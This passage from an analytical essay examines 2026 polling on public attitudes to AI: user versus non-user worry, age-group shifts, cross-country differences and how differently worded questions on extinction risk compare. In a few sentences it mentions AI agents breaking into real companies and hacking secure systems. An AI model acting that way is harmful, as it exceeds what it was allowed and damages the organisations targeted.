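The gap between users and non-users would then shrink as use spread, from 20 points to 13.5. If use calms people but something else has made everyone more worried, the gap would stay at 20. A pollster could tell these explanations apart by asking both groups the same question every year. In Annenberg's surveys, the gap between non-users and heavy users grew between spring and summer 2026. That doesn't fit the explanation that predicts a shrinking gap, but a few months of data from small groups are weak evidence of a trend.

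How far we should expect concern to fall also depends on the true gap, which may be much smaller than 20 points. Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* describes a study in which Gallup asked Americans in 2026 whether AI made them feel worried. Worry was lowest among daily users (68%), but it was higher among people who used AI less often (80%) than among those who had never used it (74%).

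Even if use caused all of these differences, its spread would barely change the national level of worry. Turning 16% of the population from non-users into occasional users would raise it by about one percentage point (0.16 × 6). Turning them into daily users instead would lower it by about one point. With samples as large as Pew's, chance alone can move a national figure by two or three points between surveys. Steady concern is therefore compatible with use calming people slightly, and is evidence only against a strong calming effect that nothing else has offset.

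### Opposite changes among younger and older Americans

Pew's overall figure has stayed level since 2024, but the figures for individual age groups have changed substantially in different directions. The table shows the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI, and the percentage who expected it to reduce the number of American jobs over the next twenty years.

| Age | Concerned, 2024 | Concerned, 2026 | Fewer jobs, 2024 | Fewer jobs, 2026 |
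|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39 | 55 | 61 | 73 |
| 30–49 | 47 | 51 | 66 | 74 |
| 50–64 | 56 | 47 | 69 | 72 |
| 65 and over | 59 | 59 | 58 | 63 |

Concern rose by 16 points among the youngest adults but fell by 9 points among people aged 50 to 64, so a theory of what changes public opinion has to explain both shifts.

Fear for jobs explains part of the pattern. Ranking the four age groups by how much the expectation of job losses grew gives the same order as ranking them by the change in general concern, a match that would happen by chance only one time in 24. But among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell although slightly more of them expected job losses, so something else must have reassured them. It could be their own use of AI, but Pew's figures can't show that. Dislike of AI may also cause the fear for jobs, since someone who has come to dislike AI for other reasons may then expect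 it to take jobs.

In Gallup's surveys, young adults became more negative about AI before the country as a whole did. The share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025, when the country as a whole still viewed AI more favourably than it had in 2023. It then rose to 47% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%.

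Some of young adults' complaints about AI may come from using it. McClain and Park note that most adults under 30 use chatbots, but are as likely to say these tools hurt their creativity as help it. A student who finds she can't start an essay without a chatbot has seen a drawback of AI that an older person who doesn't use chatbots hasn't experienced.

### The worried West

In 2026 Gallup and Microsoft began a study of attitudes to AI that will cover 140 countries. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that across the first 37, optimism outweighs concern overall, but worry is high in Western countries. According to Cave, an average of 72% of people said AI made them feel curious, happy or excited, and 41% said it made them feel worried, sad or angry.

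These percentages add up to more than 100% because people could report several feelings. In interviews with 48 people in four countries, Gallup tested a question asking whether AI made them "more hopeful or more worried". Participants resisted the choice, as Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (2026). One Indian woman called herself 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup therefore asked about each feeling separately. Its figures can't be compared directly with Pew's because Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement.

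Americans were the most worried, at 74% of those who had heard of AI, according to *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*, a report by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. The Netherlands followed at 67%, then Canada at 64%, Britain at 63%, New Zealand at 61% and Ireland at 60%. Malta was eighth at 57%. Only 36% of Americans thought AI would help their country, compared with 93% of people in China.

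Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West". The figures don't support Punto Informatico's interpretation that people are most anxious where they use AI most. Singapore, China and Israel all have a larger share of daily users than the United States, and people there feel mostly positive about AI. More than 90% of people in Vietnam expect AI to make daily life better, though only 12% use it daily, compared with 23% of Americans.

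Within almost every country, however, the heaviest users were the least worried, so inferring from America's average that its heavy users must be frightened would be an ecological fallacy. But nationality seems to matter more than use. At 68%, worry among American daily users was about the same as the Dutch average and higher than the average in any of the other 35 countries.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports a similar contrast from 25 countries in 2025. People who used the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Yet internet access is widespread in the United States and Australia, where about half of people were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across all 25 countries.

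Countries rank differently on AI use depending on whom researchers survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. Trust in AI was also high in those five countries, so use and trust seem to go together in this survey. But the survey was online, and its Nigerian participants were unusually urban and well educated. When researchers measure use across whole populations, it is higher in richer countries, where people worry more.

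### Why richer countries may worry more

Part of the difference in concern between countries comes from people who haven't formed an opinion. In 34 of the 37 countries covered by Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), more people expected AI to reduce jobs than to create them. This fear was particularly common in high-income countries. In some middle-income countries, though, around four in ten people or more weren't sure what AI would do to jobs. Concern can therefore be low in a country because people are confident or because many of them don't know yet.

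In about half of the countries, people who had heard or read a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses than people who had heard less. If awareness causes the worry, concern may rise in poorer countries as more people there hear about AI. But people who already feared for their jobs may have paid closer attention to the news.

The kind of work people do could matter too. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm. Worry about AI replacing office staff and new recruits was especially strong in advanced economies. Americans and Canadians took the most negative view of AI's effect on society, while Nigerians, Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians took the most positive. Yet Brazil was one of the five countries where, a year earlier, Pew had found about half of adults more concerned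 than excited. People can be concerned about how AI will enter their own lives and still expect their society to gain, so a country's place in a ranking may depend on the question asked.

In an interview for *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Diego-Rosell suggested that where people are already under stress, the general mood may also shape how they react to a new technology. Egypt and Palestine were the only places besides the United States where negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones. He added that Gallup's data can't separate the general mood from the reaction to AI.

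Hope and worry can also grow together. Ipsos has asked about AI in a changing set of countries since 2022. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people who said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59%, according to Stanford HAI. The share who said the products made them nervous also rose, by two or three points, to 52%. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points and excitement by 2. Robert Lee's finding about computers in 1963 may hold for AI too. If so, more useful products could make people appreciate AI more without reducing their unease.

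### Fear of extinction in the autumn polls

In September and October 2026, several American pollsters asked about the end of humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Roser quotes the question as "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?"

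Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports that 63% of participants saw at least a "moderate risk" that AI would destroy humanity. A month later, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults to rate various risks from the growth of AI. In that poll, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

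Fear did not necessarily halve in a few weeks. The table lists the answers in order and adds the stronger answers that the headline figures leave out.

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | "Very" or "somewhat" concerned about human survival | 73% |
| Politico | At least a "moderate risk" that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | "Very" concerned | 38% |
| Politico | "Significant risk" or "almost certain" | 37% |
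| ABC/Post/Ipsos | "High risk" of human extinction | 33% |
| Politico | "Almost certain" | 17% |

The share of respondents who gave strong answers was similar in all three polls, between 33% and 38%. The headline figures differ mostly because each pollster used a different cutoff for which answers to count.

The questions also measure different things. Quinnipiac asked about concern, and only about what "could potentially" happen. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may be very concerned, because everyone would die, and still tell ABC that the risk isn't high. The 73% therefore can't be read as the share of Americans who think a disaster is likely.

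Politico's 17% is the strangest result, since it would mean one in six Americans thinks extinction by AI is almost certain. Roser warns that polls that use panels anyone can join may be badly biased. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, only 3% did. If Public First drew its participants from an open panel, some of the 17% may have carelessly clicked an extreme answer.

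Wording affects answers to milder questions in the same way. When Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, only 9% chose the positive one. When Quinnipiac offered no middle answer and asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, 34% said more good. In the ABC poll, 42% called AI good for society and 57% called it bad. Support for stopping development also varies with the wording. In Politico's poll, 48% would pause it and 31% would carry on. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop until developers could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% preferred to slow down.

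Extinction also differs from takeover, which could leave everyone alive. The risk on ABC's list closest to a gradual handover was people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 62% called this a high risk, almost twice as many as for extinction. It describes personal dependence more than a permanent loss of control by society, so it is only a rough guide to concern about takeover. An AP-NORC poll found that about eight in ten Americans think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That measures what people want, and they can want this safeguard without expecting a takeover.

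When polls ask about both, more people worry about humans using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but even more worry about misuse.

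### Incidents and warnings together

By the time of these polls, Americans had heard about AI agents breaking into real companies and about researchers and executives warning of catastrophe. Either may have contributed to the high figures for extinction, but Quinnipiac's September results give no earlier figure for its survival question, so they can't show whether the fear had grown.

Answers to questions that pollsters had also asked before the summer changed little. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% did in September. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, which the Los Angeles Times published in October, 64% said it was developing too fast. This last comparison is loose because Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, but it shows no sign of a surge in concern.

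Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll that ended on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This was the highest figure since they began asking the question in March, but the September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so chance could account for the whole rise.

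These questions may be a poor measure of how the news changed people's views. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models doesn't affect a person's daily life, so she may reasonably give Quinnipiac the same answer about her daily life as in March while worrying much more about the distant future. When ABC asked about specific risks, the one most often called high, by 73% of respondents, was AI hacking secure computer systems, which AI agents had recently done. That may reflect the news, but hacking might have topped the list a year earlier too.

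Even if fear had clearly risen, it would be hard to tell whether the summer's break-ins or the warnings that soon followed had caused it. In early September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger of extinction, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and within days Public First was interviewing people for Politico. By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown.

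People therefore heard the warnings while they were still learning about the incidents. Hearing an expert talk about extinction made a break-in seem more ominous, which in turn made the expert sound less fanciful. Pollsters have no large group of Americans who heard about only one of the two, so they can't use before-and-after polls to tell which mattered more. The approaching elections and the dispute over data centres also kept AI in the news.

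A pollster could run an experiment to separate the effects of the break-in and a company leader's warning. She could randomly divide 2,000 people into four groups. The first would read an account of the break-in, the second the warning, the third both, and the fourth an unrelated article. Everyone would then answer the same question about losing control of AI. If the break-in and the warning each raised concern by 3 points alone but by 12 points together, they would be reinforcing each other. Detecting the 3-point effects would take far more than 500 people per group. The experiment would also measure only what people feel minutes after reading, and many participants would already have heard the news.

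How much an argument moves people probably depends on whether they believe the person making it. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in a Politico poll reported by the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet (*ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*), about half of the participants thought AI executives believed their own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The two results are compatible if people discount executives' promises about their products but take their warnings more seriously.
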